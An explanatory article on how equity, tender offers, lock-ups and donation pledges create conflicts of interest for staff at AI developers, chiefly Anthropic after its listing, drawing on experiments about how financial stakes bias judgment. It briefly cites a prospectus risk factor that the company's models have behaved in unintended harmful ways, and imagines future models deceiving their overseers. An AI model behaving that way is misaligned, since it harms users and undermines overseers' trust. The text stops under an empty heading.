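# Pledging, refusing or selling equity to reduce conflicts of interest at AI developers

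## How equity gives AI developers' staff a conflict of interest

Companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, pay their staff partly in equity, such as shares or options, whose value rises and falls with the company's. The same staff test new models for dangerous abilities, advise on whether to release them, and tell governments and the public how large the risks are. As these companies' valuations rose, many employees' equity probably came to be worth more than everything else they owned. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026, at an offer price that valued it at about $1.5 trillion, counting all options and promised shares.

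Some people shrink such a stake by selling their shares, or avoid it by declining them. Others make a donation pledge, a promise to give a stated share of their equity or wealth to charity, which may or may not be legally binding. Ending or reducing a stake by selling, giving away or forfeiting equity is called divesting. A company can also leave the stakes unchanged and give certain decisions to people who are financially disinterested, meaning that they have no personal financial stake in the company they oversee. Supporters hope these measures make judgments about AI risk more reliable, or at least easier for outsiders to believe, though a measure may do one without the other.

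### How staff come to own equity

An equity grant is a company's promise of shares or of something that can turn into shares. Early employees of a startup usually receive stock options, which let them buy shares later at a price the company sets at the time of the grant. Later employees more often receive restricted stock units, which become shares at no cost once the holder meets certain conditions. Before its restructuring, OpenAI gave employees profit participation units, which are claims on the company's profits, instead of ordinary shares.

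Employees own the equity they are granted only once it vests, which happens on a schedule. At Anthropic, most restricted stock units require four years of service. They also had a second condition, which was met only when US regulators declared the company's share registration effective, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. If the listing had never happened, an employee who had served all four years would still have received no shares from those units.

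Employees who leave before all their equity has vested normally forfeit the rest, and at Anthropic that is a great deal. The company grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 at the end of September 2026, according to the final prospectus (the document a company must give investors before it sells them shares), as cited in Bercea's *Anthropic IPO*. At least four in five employees had therefore worked there for less than two years when trading began, and on a four-year schedule less than half of their first grant had vested.

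Shares in a private company have no open market, so staff depend on tender offers, which are organised chances to sell some of their equity. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20% of the shares of anyone with at least two years' service, at a company valuation of $61.5 billion and with a cap of $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. An employee who sold the maximum still kept at least four-fifths of her shares, so her gain or loss from any change in the company's value shrank by at most a fifth. Dylan Sloan's *Anthropic founders' combined wealth jumps to $166 bn after record IPO*, for Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, took part in tender offers in June 2025 and April 2026.

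A listing creates an open market for shares, but insiders may not sell or transfer most of theirs during the lock-up, a period after the listing. According to Bercea's timetable for Anthropic, up to 315 million shares belonging to staff, former staff and directors other than the founders were released from the lock-up on the first trading day. Four more releases, each of up to 303 or 353 million shares, follow between mid-December 2026 and early February 2027. Up to 1.7 billion shares are then released after the annual results, and the last staff shares by May 17, 2027. The seven co-founders and some large holders may have to wait until November 18, 2027. According to an Associated Press story carried by KSL, many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring. An employee who decided on the day of the listing that she wanted no stake in the company would have had to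 keep most of it for months.

### What makes this a conflict of interest

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. In "Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest" (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 1993), the political philosopher Dennis Thompson distinguished a professional's primary interest, such as the health of a patient or the validity of a study, from secondary interests such as income. A professional has a conflict of interest when a secondary interest could distort their judgment about the primary one, whether or not it does.

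The primary interest of someone at an AI developer is to judge correctly how dangerous a system is and to act on that judgment. The value of her shares is a secondary interest, and she has a conflict of interest from the day she receives the grant. An evaluator who would have reached the same verdict without any shares has a conflict just as much as a colleague who shades his results, so saying that she has one doesn't accuse her of wrongdoing. Thompson thought most secondary interests were legitimate. He wanted rules about them because outsiders can rarely tell whether money swayed a judgment, so a rule has to address the situation rather than the motive.

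He also held that a conflict is more severe when the secondary interest is more likely to have an influence and when that influence would do more harm. He assumed that, within limits, a larger sum makes influence more likely.

### How large the stakes are

Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders holds shares worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. The company's amended prospectus listed 245,259,100 shares for Dario Amodei as of September 30, 2026, and between 241 and 244 million for each of the other six, Financial Express reported. Amodei's count includes some shares that he votes by proxy, and each founder then sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering. CBS News, in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each in record IPO*, put Amodei's remaining holding at 237.3 million shares. At the offer price, the prospectus count for Amodei comes to $20.4 billion and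 the CBS count to $19.7 billion.

Suppose that Anthropic finds a new model too dangerous to release and holds it back for several months, and investors respond by marking the shares down by 10%. Amodei would become about $2 billion poorer on paper, though he cannot yet sell most of his shares and the price may recover. This figure ignores his revocable pledge to give 80% of his equity to charity. A 10% move in the share price would not be unusual. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, according to Sloan, and that day's gain added roughly $3.4 billion to Amodei's holding. Each founder raised about $280 million by selling shares in the offering, but this was only about 1.4% of Amodei's shares, so it did little to reduce his exposure to such swings.

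The 10% is an assumption, but there is good reason to expect such news to lower the price. The Indian Express, in *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, summarised a draft of the prospectus in which Anthropic told investors that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. The company also says that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled people.

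The figures for ordinary employees are much less reliable. CBS News cited a CNBC estimate that the typical Anthropic worker could be worth more than $40 million. Eastern Eye's *Anthropic's $1.5tn IPO puts seven co-founders on path to $20bn fortunes each* reports a much lower estimate from the research firm Sacra, that about 2,800 current and former employees held vested equity of at least $1 million. If Sacra is right, at most slightly more than half of current employees hold that much vested equity. The $40 million figure probably includes unvested equity, or is an average raised by a few hundred very large holdings. Anthropic has not disclosed how equity is distributed among its staff, and Reuters, which first reported Sacra's estimate, could not verify it. The total is more reliable because it comes from the company's filing, which shows that employees with stock options had paper gains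 of $119 billion at the end of September, about $73 billion of it vested.

No reliable figure exists for a typical employee's equity, but examples can show the range of what staff could lose. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reported base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for senior software engineers at Anthropic. If the equity's value fell by 10%, an engineer holding $1 million would lose $100,000, about a quarter to a third of a year's base pay. An engineer holding $40 million would lose $4 million, about 10 to 12.5 years' base pay.

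Dollar amounts are a poor measure of how strongly equity influences each person. After the fall in the example, Amodei would still have $18 billion and could buy everything he could before, while the engineer with $1 million might lose the deposit on a house.

### Three routes from equity to judgment

Equity can affect what people at an AI developer conclude or say in three ways, and the remedies do not all address the same one.

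A person can be knowingly dishonest in the company's favour. For example, an evaluator might understand that a test result is alarming but play it down in her report because a delay would cost her money.

Equity can also bias an employee's beliefs without her noticing. She finds the harmless explanation of a result a little more convincing than she would without the equity, and she asks for stronger evidence of danger than of safety. Because she sincerely believes what she reports, neither appealing to her integrity nor looking for lies would reveal the bias.

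An employee whose judgment is sound may still keep it to herself if her employer can threaten her equity. The employer might cancel or take back equity she has already earned, which is called a clawback, or exclude her from the next tender offer, which in a private company may be the only chance to sell. OpenAI's exit terms, which were publicly disputed in 2024, put departing employees' vested equity at risk if they would not sign a non-disparagement agreement, a contract not to criticise the company even with true or public information.

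Selling equity reduces all three problems. The value of cash does not depend on how the company performs, and a former employer cannot easily take it away. Refusing equity at the outset does the same, but the person who refuses gives up more money. Both work only in proportion to the amount sold or refused, so someone who sells a fifth of her shares still has four-fifths of the problem.

A pledge to donate equity weakens an employee's motive to knowingly favour the company, at least where that motive is personal enrichment. It is much less certain to stop her beliefs from drifting in the company's favour, because if she cares about her chosen charities, she still has a reason to want the shares to rise. A pledge also gives no protection against threats while she still owns the shares, since the company can cancel pledged equity as easily as any other equity. A completed gift is safer because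 she no longer has the equity to lose. Many donors give through a donor-advised fund, a charitable account to which gifts are irrevocable, though the donor still recommends who receives the money. Anthropic also matches employees' equity donations with its own shares, KSL reported. The match makes giving more attractive, but it also increases the sum that the donor's charities stand to gain from a rising share price.

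If people with no financial stake in the company make the decisions, staff whose equity might bias their judgment no longer have the final say. Those staff can still influence the evidence, because outside overseers usually depend on them to learn what a model can do. A contract that forbids the company to touch vested equity stops it from threatening to take that equity away, but doesn't stop staff from being dishonest or their judgment from drifting toward their financial interests.

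### Worries about money before the listing

Anthropic's leaders have taken the problem seriously. According to Fore, Amodei has worried that the sums on offer make it harder to keep a workforce that cares about the company's mission. The company has reportedly begun asking job candidates how they would feel if it one day abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, that he had answered honestly that he would not be happy.

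The question is sensible, but it screens candidates poorly. Fore found that some candidates spend more than $4,000 on private coaching for these interviews. A coached candidate will know what the company hopes to hear, and even an honest answer describes how a person feels before she owns any shares. The interview might catch some people who would knowingly put money first, but it is unlikely to catch those whose beliefs will gradually change after they join.

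Amodei has also warned that AI could concentrate wealth enough to "break society". This is a separate concern about inequality, which would apply even if no shareholder had to judge a risk.

In September 2026 Amodei called on AI developers to slow the development of more powerful models, while Anthropic told investors in its draft prospectus that its business needed a steady supply of them. Both statements can be sincere, since a company may want an industry-wide slowdown and still believe that slowing down alone would do it too much harm. But anyone at Anthropic who argues for a pause is opposing the source of growth on which the value of their own shares depends.

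### The case for paying staff in equity

The strongest practical argument for equity is recruitment. Anthropic competes for researchers with Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and it made an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025, so it could hardly have matched their offers in cash alone. If a developer that takes safety seriously paid no equity, many of the people it wanted would go to a rival, where they would own shares anyway and might work under looser rules. Equity that vests over four years also makes it expensive for staff to leave, which helps because safety work depends on people who know a company's models and its past mistakes.

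Defenders of equity can also say that it gives staff an interest in the company's survival, since a serious accident would hurt the shares. An employee whose wealth depends on the company ten years from now has good reason to prevent a disaster next year. The first of the 88 risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus is that its models have behaved, and may again behave, in unintended and harmful ways, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

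This argument is stronger for accidents that mainly damage the company than for the catastrophes that worry people most about AI, because a shareholder can lose no more than her shares, however great the harm to everyone else. It also depends on how long she has to hold them. An employee who can sell everything in May 2027 has little financial reason to care about a risk that will come to light in 2030. Longer vesting and lock-ups would give her a greater financial stake in the company's long-term future, but they would also stop her from divesting if she wanted to.

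Unvested shares give a careful engineer a reason to stay, but they also make it expensive for her to resign in protest, since she would forfeit them. If she has already sold a few million dollars' worth of shares, she can afford to resign over a release she thinks is reckless, and to say why.

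## What experiments show about owning a stake and then losing it

An employee who has sold her shares can speak frankly about a risky release without losing money on them, but the sale may not change her opinion. Comparing staff who own a lot of equity with staff who own little wouldn't show whether it does, because people who expect an AI developer's models to be safe and profitable are more likely to join the company and keep its shares. They may have been optimistic before they owned any equity. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning stakes at random. If the groups' opinions then differ by more than chance would explain, the stakes caused the difference.

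### How ownership changes beliefs

The most lifelike of these experiments took place in Israel in the weeks before the March 2015 general election. For *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2019) recruited 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters from an online panel. They put 309 in a control group and offered the other 1,036 a financial asset worth about $50 or $100. Most of these assets tracked Israeli or Palestinian shares, and the rest were vouchers for buying into a share index. Every week the owners received a price update and could buy or sell up to a tenth of their holding. Anyone who didn't enter a decision lost that tenth, which gave owners a reason to keep watching the market.

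Jha and Shayo asked about politics in separate surveys, and almost no participants noticed a connection. At the end, they asked participants what researchers could learn from the study, and only eight mentioned the elections or anything else political.

In the control group, 24.8% voted for left-wing parties, which in Israel means parties that wanted to restart peace talks with the Palestinians, compared with 30.9% of the voters offered assets. Support for the right, which was sceptical of talks, was 35.8% in the control group and 31.2% among those offered assets. After adjustment for the voters' characteristics, the left's gain is statistically fairly secure (p = 0.011) and the right's loss less so (p = 0.066).

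Greed is a poor explanation for the change in votes, even though share prices in the region tend to rise when peace looks more likely and the votes moved in the direction that would have helped the owners' assets. While the experiment ran, a one-point rise in the right's predicted vote share went with a fall of about 1.6% in the Israeli shares. The owner of a $100 holding would have lost $1.60, and a single vote could not have prevented it. Owners were also no more likely than the control group to expect a peace agreement to make them personally better off. They did expect it to do more for Israel's economy than the control group did, and they were somewhat more likely to call economic questions the country's most important issue, though both estimates are imprecise. Jha and Shayo calculated that these two changes could account for about 30% of the effect on support for peace initiatives.

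If Jha and Shayo are right, a stake can change opinions by directing attention, even when the owner has no wish to reach a particular conclusion. An engineer with equity has a reason to follow her company's revenue, its rivals' releases and its share price. She may come to see the cost of a delay vividly while the harm it might prevent stays abstract. The effect may be weaker for AI staff, who probably follow their industry closely whether or not they own shares in it. In Israel, it tended to be larger among people who had not recently traded shares. Jha and Shayo also showed only that ownership changes opinions, not that it makes them worse, and some Israeli voters may have learned something true about what conflict costs.

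*Ownership, Learning, and Beliefs* (Hartzmark, Hirshman and Imas, 2021) provides better evidence of error. Participants received the same good or bad news about goods they owned and goods they didn't. For goods they didn't own, their reactions came close to Bayes' rule, the formula for updating an estimate in the light of evidence. They overreacted to news about goods they owned, becoming too optimistic after good news and too pessimistic after bad news.

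Owners of an object usually demand more for it than other people will pay. Chicago Booth Review's *People Overreact to News about Stocks (and Other Things) They Own* reports that good reviews of a charger, one of the goods tested, roughly doubled this gap, and bad reviews eliminated it.

Ownership doesn't always make people more optimistic about what they own. On this evidence, a shareholder at an AI developer might overreact to an alarming test result as readily as to a reassuring one. The comparison may have limits, however, because the owner of a charger did not build it and has no say over its reviews, whereas an engineer who helped to build a model can often choose which further tests to run and how to describe the results.

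*Wishful Thinking* (Mayraz, 2011) tests whether people's predictions depend on which outcome would benefit them. Subjects looked at the past prices of a financial asset and predicted its price at a later date. All earned a bonus for accuracy, and each also received an award that didn't depend on the prediction. This award rose with the asset's price for some subjects and fell for others. Those who gained from high prices made significantly higher predictions. Both groups had a reason to study the chart closely, so attention alone can't explain the difference.

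Subjects tended to predict the outcome they hoped for, even though they could have reduced their risk by predicting the opposite. For example, a subject whose award grew with the price could have insured herself against a low price by predicting one, because the accuracy bonus would then have made up for her poor award.

Mayraz also found less bias where the charts left less subjective uncertainty. This may be why his subjects leaned towards good news while the owners in the ownership studies overreacted to both good and bad news. A review is plainly good or bad, but a price chart leaves room for interpretation. Evidence about AI also varies in how much room it leaves. Wishful thinking can much more easily lead an evaluator to dismiss the chance that a later model will deceive its overseers than a working cyberattack she has just watched a model carry out. The worst risks are mostly uncertain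 ones, like future deception.

### Whether a smaller stake means a smaller bias

Most measures that AI staff take reduce their stake without eliminating it. The experiments only weakly support Thompson's assumption that larger sums have more influence.

Jha and Shayo found that $50 worth of assets changed votes almost as much as $100. They also compared voters who started with shares with voters who started with vouchers. Because of the weekly trading limit, the first group held at least 66% of its portfolio in shares on election day, and the voucher group held at most 35%. The effect on votes was still no smaller in the voucher group. The value of the shares a voter held that day made no detectable difference.

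Mayraz found the same bias however much he paid participants for an accurate prediction. That payment is separate from their stake in a high or low price, so the result is limited evidence about how the size of a stake affects bias. It does suggest that paying staff bonuses for accurate risk assessments, while leaving their equity alone, might do little to reduce their bias.

In medicine, gifts as small as a single meal are associated with differences in what physicians prescribe. *Pharmaceutical Industry–Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns for Medicare Beneficiaries* (DeJong et al., 2016) linked records of drug companies' payments to the prescriptions of 279,669 American physicians. Nearly all the payments were meals, worth less than $20 on average. Physicians who had accepted a single meal promoting one of four brand-name drugs were more likely to prescribe that drug over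 its alternatives than physicians who had accepted none. The odds were 18% higher for the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin and more than twice as high for the antidepressant desvenlafaxine.

This study is observational, so it can't show that the meals caused the prescriptions. Sales representatives may prefer to feed doctors who already like their product, and the sales talk that comes with the meal may also affect what doctors prescribe. A meal is also a gift, which may create a sense of obligation that shares do not. Doctors who accepted more meals, or meals costing more than $20, prescribed the promoted drugs at still higher rates. The study is therefore stronger evidence that small sums can matter than that the size of the sum makes no difference.

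Suppose that someone gives up 80% of her equity, and that her bias is proportional to *Sᵃ*, where *S* is the size of her stake and *a* measures how strongly bias depends on size. If *a* is 1, her bias also falls by 80%. If *a* is close to 0, her bias barely changes, because almost any stake produces nearly the same bias. None of these researchers estimated *a*, so the values below are only illustrations.

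| Value of *a* | Bias left after giving up 80% | Share of the stake she may keep if her bias is to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 67% | about 6% |
| 0.1 | 85% | about 0.1% |

If "almost as effective" in the Israeli experiment means 90% as effective, *a* would be about 0.15, and a person who gave up 80% of her stake would keep 78% of her bias. In the last row, a founder with $20 billion would have to get down to about $20 million to halve her bias.

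If bias depends only weakly on the size of a stake, the engineers who run the tests would deserve nearly as much scrutiny as the executives who read the results. With *a* at 0.1, a founder with $20 billion would have less than three times the bias of an engineer with $1 million, although the founder's stake would be 20,000 times as large.

There are good reasons not to apply the Israeli figure directly to AI developers. If those voters changed their minds because they began following the market, it is unsurprising that $50 worked about as well as $100, since either sum gave them a reason to look. Wishful thinking may depend more on the size of the stake, and so may deliberate dishonesty, because someone who knowingly plays down a danger for money presumably cares how much money it is. Someone who keeps 20% of her equity has therefore probably removed most of her temptation to lie and most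 of her vulnerability to threats, but she may have reduced the unnoticed drift in her beliefs much less.

The sums in the experiment were also small. The larger endowment was 400 shekels, and the average Israeli earned 312 shekels a day in 2014. Jha and Shayo warn that their results don't rule out a direct effect of larger stakes on political behaviour. An executive who delays a model may well move her company's share price, whereas a voter could not move the market. None of the experiments described here tested staff at AI developers, who know far more about their subject than the participants knew about theirs. That expertise might protect them from wishful thinking, or it might help them find better arguments for what they would like to believe.

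### What remains after the incentive has gone

Selling everything would reduce *S* to zero, so the formula would predict no bias. Chen and Gesche tested this prediction in *Removing Commissions Does not Restore Impartial Advice* (2016). They asked people acting as advisers to recommend one of three risky investments to a client who knew neither the possible earnings nor the odds. Option A was so risky that only people who enjoy risk should have wanted it. More than half of the advisers who were offered a small bonus for recommending A did so, but almost nobody recommended it without the bonus.

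Every adviser then chose one of the three options for herself, with no bonus for anyone. A little under 10% of the control group chose A, and advisers who had earlier been offered the bonus were almost three times as likely to choose it. These advisers were now risking their own money, so one who had merely lied to a client for the bonus would have had no reason to follow her own bad advice.

Finally, the advisers made a recommendation to a second client, again without a bonus. According to Chen and Gesche's summary, 30% of those who had once been offered the bonus recommended A, compared with almost none of the control group. Their paper gives a lower figure, 22.9%. According to the abstract of a later version, *Persistent bias in advice-giving*, advisers with a past bonus chose or recommended the risky option up to six times as often as the others.

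Removing the bonus eliminated a good part of the bias, as the share of advisers recommending A fell from more than half to less than a third. Chen and Gesche argue that the remaining bias came from the advisers' wish to think well of themselves. An adviser who recommends A for a bonus and drops it as soon as the bonus ends has shown herself that money can sway her. She can avoid that conclusion by deciding that A was a good choice all along. Chen and Gesche expect bias to persist in the same way among financial advisers after a ban on commissions, and they also mention experts who advise policymakers on an industry they once had ties to.

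An evaluator who judged a model safe while she owned shares would be in a similar position after selling them. If she now judged a similar model dangerous, she might have to admit that the shares had influenced her before. The pressure to stay consistent should be weaker for a new kind of risk on which she has taken no position.

The Israeli experiment also included people who lost their stake. Jha and Shayo cashed out a third of the asset group on the weekend before the election and let the rest trade until two weeks after it. On a scale from 0 for a vote for the right to 1 for a vote for the left, voters who still held assets on election day had shifted by 0.038 compared with the control group. Those who had just been cashed out had shifted by 0.077, so losing the stake had not returned their opinions to where they started. One possible reason for the larger shift is that some of them had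 turned paper losses into real ones, which may have made them more sensitive to risk.

A year later the researchers reached 943 of the original participants and asked how they would vote if an election were held that day. Those who had been offered assets still leaned further left, by 0.040 on the same scale. They were also about six percentage points more likely to read financial news.

These two experiments suggest different reasons why a belief might outlast the stake that produced it. Chen and Gesche's advisers were protecting their self-image, which gives us no reason to trust the beliefs they kept. The Israeli voters had kept following economic news, and some of what they learned may have been true. A former shareholder's opinion could persist for either reason, and she may not know which.

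Neither experiment resembles several years of work at an AI developer. The Israeli participants held their assets for at most about two months, and the advisers were offered a single bonus. An employee holds her equity for years, among colleagues who hold it too, and makes many judgments in that time, so she has more past positions to defend than any adviser had in the laboratory. She also has more time after selling in which the bias might fade, but a one-year follow-up of voters is weak evidence of how fast that would happen.

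### Why the order of stake and evidence matters

If past judgments sustain a person's bias, it matters whether she knew of her stake when she made them. Several experiments have varied whether participants knew of their stake when making judgments.

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) had pairs of students negotiate a settlement in a lawsuit over a traffic accident. One student played the injured plaintiff and the other the defendant, and both read the same case materials. When students learned their roles before reading, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned them afterwards. The students also guessed what a judge would award, and the gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' guesses was much wider when they had known their roles while reading. Both groups knew their roles by the time they negotiated, so they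 differed only in whether they had a side while interpreting the evidence.

In *Bribing the Self* (Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues, 2020), advisers compared two investments and recommended one to a client, knowing that one of the recommendations would earn them a commission. Some learned which one before comparing the investments, and others only after privately forming an opinion. Advisers who knew from the start were more likely to recommend the investment that earned them a commission. An adviser who has already concluded that the other investment is better has to lie knowingly to earn the commission, and many people won't. If she knows about the commission first, she can let it influence her comparison and then give her advice sincerely.

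Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023) asked advisers whether they would rather first see the evidence or learn which recommendation would pay them. In *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, which reports experiments with more than 9,000 participants, about 30% preferred to see the evidence first. More than 40% preferred to see the incentive first, even though waiting carried no penalty. The researchers then granted or denied these preferences at random. The order curbed or encouraged self-serving advice only when the adviser had wanted that order. Precautions might therefore help a company less when it forces them on unwilling staff than the behaviour of volunteers would suggest.

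At AI developers, equity is nearly always part of the job offer, so a new evaluator knows she will profit from the company's growth before she sees her first internal test result. If she sells everything when the lock-up ends in 2027, she will already have interpreted years of evidence while holding a stake. A colleague who refused equity when he was hired will have read the same results without one. The closest comparison is the second recommendation in Chen and Gesche's experiment, where 23% to 30% of the advisers who had once been offered a bonus still gave the bad advice, while almost none of those who had never been offered one did.

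That comparison makes refusing equity look somewhat more effective than it is. The control group had never been offered a bonus, whereas a person who refuses equity in an AI company knows what she turned down. She also arrives with opinions, since she chose to work there, and she still depends on the company for her salary and career. And if people adjust their beliefs to protect their self-image, someone who gave up several million dollars because she believes AI is dangerous has a reason to keep believing it.

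## Donation pledges on AI company shares

Staff who already own equity can sell it or give it away, and many at Anthropic have promised to donate some of theirs. The seven co-founders say they will donate 80% of their equity, worth about $112 billion at the offer price, KSL reported. About half of the company's employees take part in a programme in which Anthropic matches the shares they donate, according to Hürriyet Daily News. When the company listed, most of the promised shares still belonged to the people who had promised them.

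### The founders' pledge

Dario Amodei announced the pledge in an essay in January 2026, without naming a deadline or recipients. According to *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026), the founders promised 80% of their wealth. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, which draws on a draft of the prospectus, describes a promise of 80% of their equity. The two are almost the same while nearly all the founders' money is in Anthropic, but they would differ if the founders sold shares and bought other assets.

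In its prospectus, Anthropic reportedly calls the founders' pledges voluntary, revocable and not legally binding. A founder could therefore withdraw a pledge without breaking the law or getting anyone's permission. The only deterrent would be having to explain the decision publicly, though that may be a strong deterrent for someone who runs a company that relies on its reputation for good intentions.

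A percentage pledge also doesn't limit how much the person keeps. When Amodei announced the pledge, Forbes put each founder's fortune at about $3.7 billion, which did not yet reflect the company's latest fundraising talks. Ten months later, the fifth that each founder would keep was worth about $4 billion at the offer price.

Anthropic says that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the "public good". This total appears to include the founders' pledge, employees' donations, the company's match and a new company-run Public Benefit Fund. The founders held about 1.7 billion of the company's roughly 16.9 billion shares at the end of September, according to counts listed by Bercea. Four-fifths of their shares would be about 8% of the company. If the 20% includes those shares, about two-fifths of it depends on promises that the seven founders are free to withdraw.

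### The employee programme

An employee who donates vested shares to charity can have Anthropic add shares of its own. The company's job advertisements once offered three shares for every share donated, on up to 50% of an employee's equity grant. Later advertisements reduced this to one share for every share donated, on up to 25% of the grant. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* reports that the one-for-one rate applies to staff whose offer letters date from May 17, 2024 or later. A charity therefore receives 400 shares in total when a longer-serving employee donates 100, and 200 when a newer employee does.

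Employees may give more than the cap, but Anthropic doesn't match the excess. A newer employee who gives the maximum matched amount keeps three-quarters of her grant, and an early employee who does so keeps half. Both caps are far below the 80% that the founders have pledged.

Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges that employees made before September 30, 2026, according to UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion and that the company's match could be worth about $53 billion. These estimates imply an average of 2.3 matching shares for each share pledged. If every pledge is matched at either three-for-one or one-for-one, staff on the higher rate made about two-thirds of the pledges by value. They joined when Anthropic was worth far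 less, so they have more to give.

Staff had actually given much less by the autumn. Protos found in the prospectus that employees donated shares in August 2026 and that Anthropic matched the donations in October with about 28 million non-voting Class N shares, worth about $2 billion. Employees must have given between 9 million shares, if all of them were on the three-for-one rate, and 28 million, if none were. The October match equals about 5% of the number of shares Anthropic has reserved for pledges.

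Anthropic's commitment looks firmer than its employees', because the company has set shares aside to meet its obligations, whereas TechCrunch's total still depends on employees honoring their pledges. Besides the match, pledging gives employees votes on certain special matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged, as thezvi explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

### OpenAI's restrictions

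In 2025, OpenAI staff complained that they could not donate their equity. OpenAI has since allowed some donations. Staff of a private company usually need its consent to transfer equity to anyone, including a charity, so the company can block a donation.

An OpenAI employee who wanted to give during that time could sell shares in a tender offer and donate the cash, but she would normally owe tax on her gain. In the United States, a donor who gives shares directly generally avoids that tax. Between tender offers, she could only promise to give later, and her wealth still rose and fell with OpenAI's value in the meantime. Few outsiders could have distinguished her from a colleague who did not want to give.

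### How hard each promise is to undo

The forms of giving differ most in what a donor would have to do to get her shares back.

| Form | What it takes to undo it | Shares the donor still owns |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | A change of mind and some embarrassment | All |
| Signed pledge | A broken promise, and perhaps a lawsuit | All |
| Irrevocable transfer to a donor-advised fund | The donor can't undo it, but she still recommends who gets the money | None of those transferred |
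| Completed gift to a working charity | The donor can't undo it and has no further control, beyond any conditions she attached | None of those given |

The strength of a signed pledge depends on who could enforce it. American courts sometimes hold a donor to a written promise to a particular charity, especially if the charity has already spent money relying on it. If the donor promised only to give to charity in general, it is unclear which charity could sue. An employee who wants to bind herself would therefore do better to sign an agreement with a named recipient to give a stated number of shares by a stated date.

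The difference between a pledge and a completed gift matters in a divorce, when a spouse has reason to look for assets the donor still controls. According to National Law Review's *Whose Charity Is It Anyway?* (2026), money already in an irrevocable donor-advised fund generally falls outside the property to be divided, but donations pledged and not yet paid remain open to negotiation. If an Anthropic founder divorced before completing her gifts, her spouse might have a claim on shares she had publicly promised to charity.

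How binding a transfer is depends on the legal entity that receives it. Donors sometimes put money into a limited liability company that they control. The company does not have to give anything away, and the donors can take the money back. Steven Dean, a law professor, made the same point about Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund in Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026). A private foundation is more binding, though Dean notes that it has to give away only 5% of its assets each year.

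The biggest step in the table is from signing a pledge to transferring the shares. Before the transfer, a fall in the share price reduces the donor's wealth on paper by as much as if she had pledged nothing. After a transfer to a donor-advised fund, the fund bears any loss. A working charity can usually spend the money sooner than a donor-advised fund will pass it on, but the choice between them does not affect the donor's own wealth.

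### What the lock-up allows

Because of the lock-up, the founders can't yet transfer most of the shares they promised. If they have to wait until it ends in November 2027, almost 22 months will have passed since Amodei announced the pledge. Until then, a founder who intends to give 80% away owns nearly as many shares as one who has privately decided not to, and outsiders have little evidence to tell them apart.

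The founders will probably decide on several new models in that time while still legally owning nearly all the equity they had when they made the pledge.

The lock-up does not fully excuse delays in giving. The August donations show that Anthropic could arrange gifts while it was still private. A lock-up is a contract, so companies and their bankers can agree to exceptions. The founders also have cash to give because they sold some shares in the offering. According to KSL, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that at least one co-founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children. Such a gift would be some evidence of willingness to give, but it would reduce the founder's stake in Anthropic only if it were made in shares.

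### Whether people who pledge go on to give

The closest precedent is the Giving Pledge, which Warren Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates launched in 2010. Billionaires who sign it promise to give away more than half their wealth, during their lives or in their wills. Like the Anthropic founders' promise, it is a public moral commitment that nobody can enforce. More than 250 had signed by 2025, according to WSOC-TV's *Warren Buffett’s philanthropy set a new bar for the ultrawealthy*.

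The Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank critical of billionaire philanthropy, examined the record of Giving Pledge signatories in *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025). Among the original American signatories still alive, it found that only Laura and John Arnold had given away enough to fulfil the pledge. Of the 22 American signatories who had died, it judged that eight had fulfilled it. The combined wealth of the 32 original signatories who were still billionaires had grown by 283% since 2010, without adjusting for inflation.

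The figure for living signatories makes them look worse than it should, because someone who plans to give in their will has not broken the pledge. Signatories who have died are a fairer test. Only about a third of them kept the pledge, though 22 people are too few to give a precise rate. They also had decades to change their minds, and most did not make their fortunes at a company whose staff and customers would have noticed if they broke the pledge. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told KSL that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", although he thinks AI wealth may push its owners to give more urgently.

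The growth in pledgers' wealth matters more for a conflict of interest than the rate of broken promises. In 2006, when Buffett's fortune was worth $44 billion, he pledged more than 99% of it, and over the next two decades he steadily gave nearly $50 billion to the Gates Foundation. He still had more than $156 billion, over three times his 2006 fortune, which he directed his children to give away by the end of 2034. If Anthropic's shares rise faster than a founder donates them, she could keep every promise on schedule and still see the value of her stake grow for years.

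Buffett also changed the recipient. He had promised the money to the Gates Foundation, but in 2026 he decided to leave the rest to foundations that his children run. The change did not return any money to him, but it shows that even a sincere donor may feel free to change the terms of a pledge.

Anthropic's employees may be more likely than the billionaires to complete their gifts. The match gives them a strong reason to do so, since an early employee who backs out costs her charity four dollars for every dollar she keeps. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, a donor-advised fund provider that works with Anthropic, expects this generation to give quickly, though his business depends on such gifts.

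### How much exposure a pledge removes

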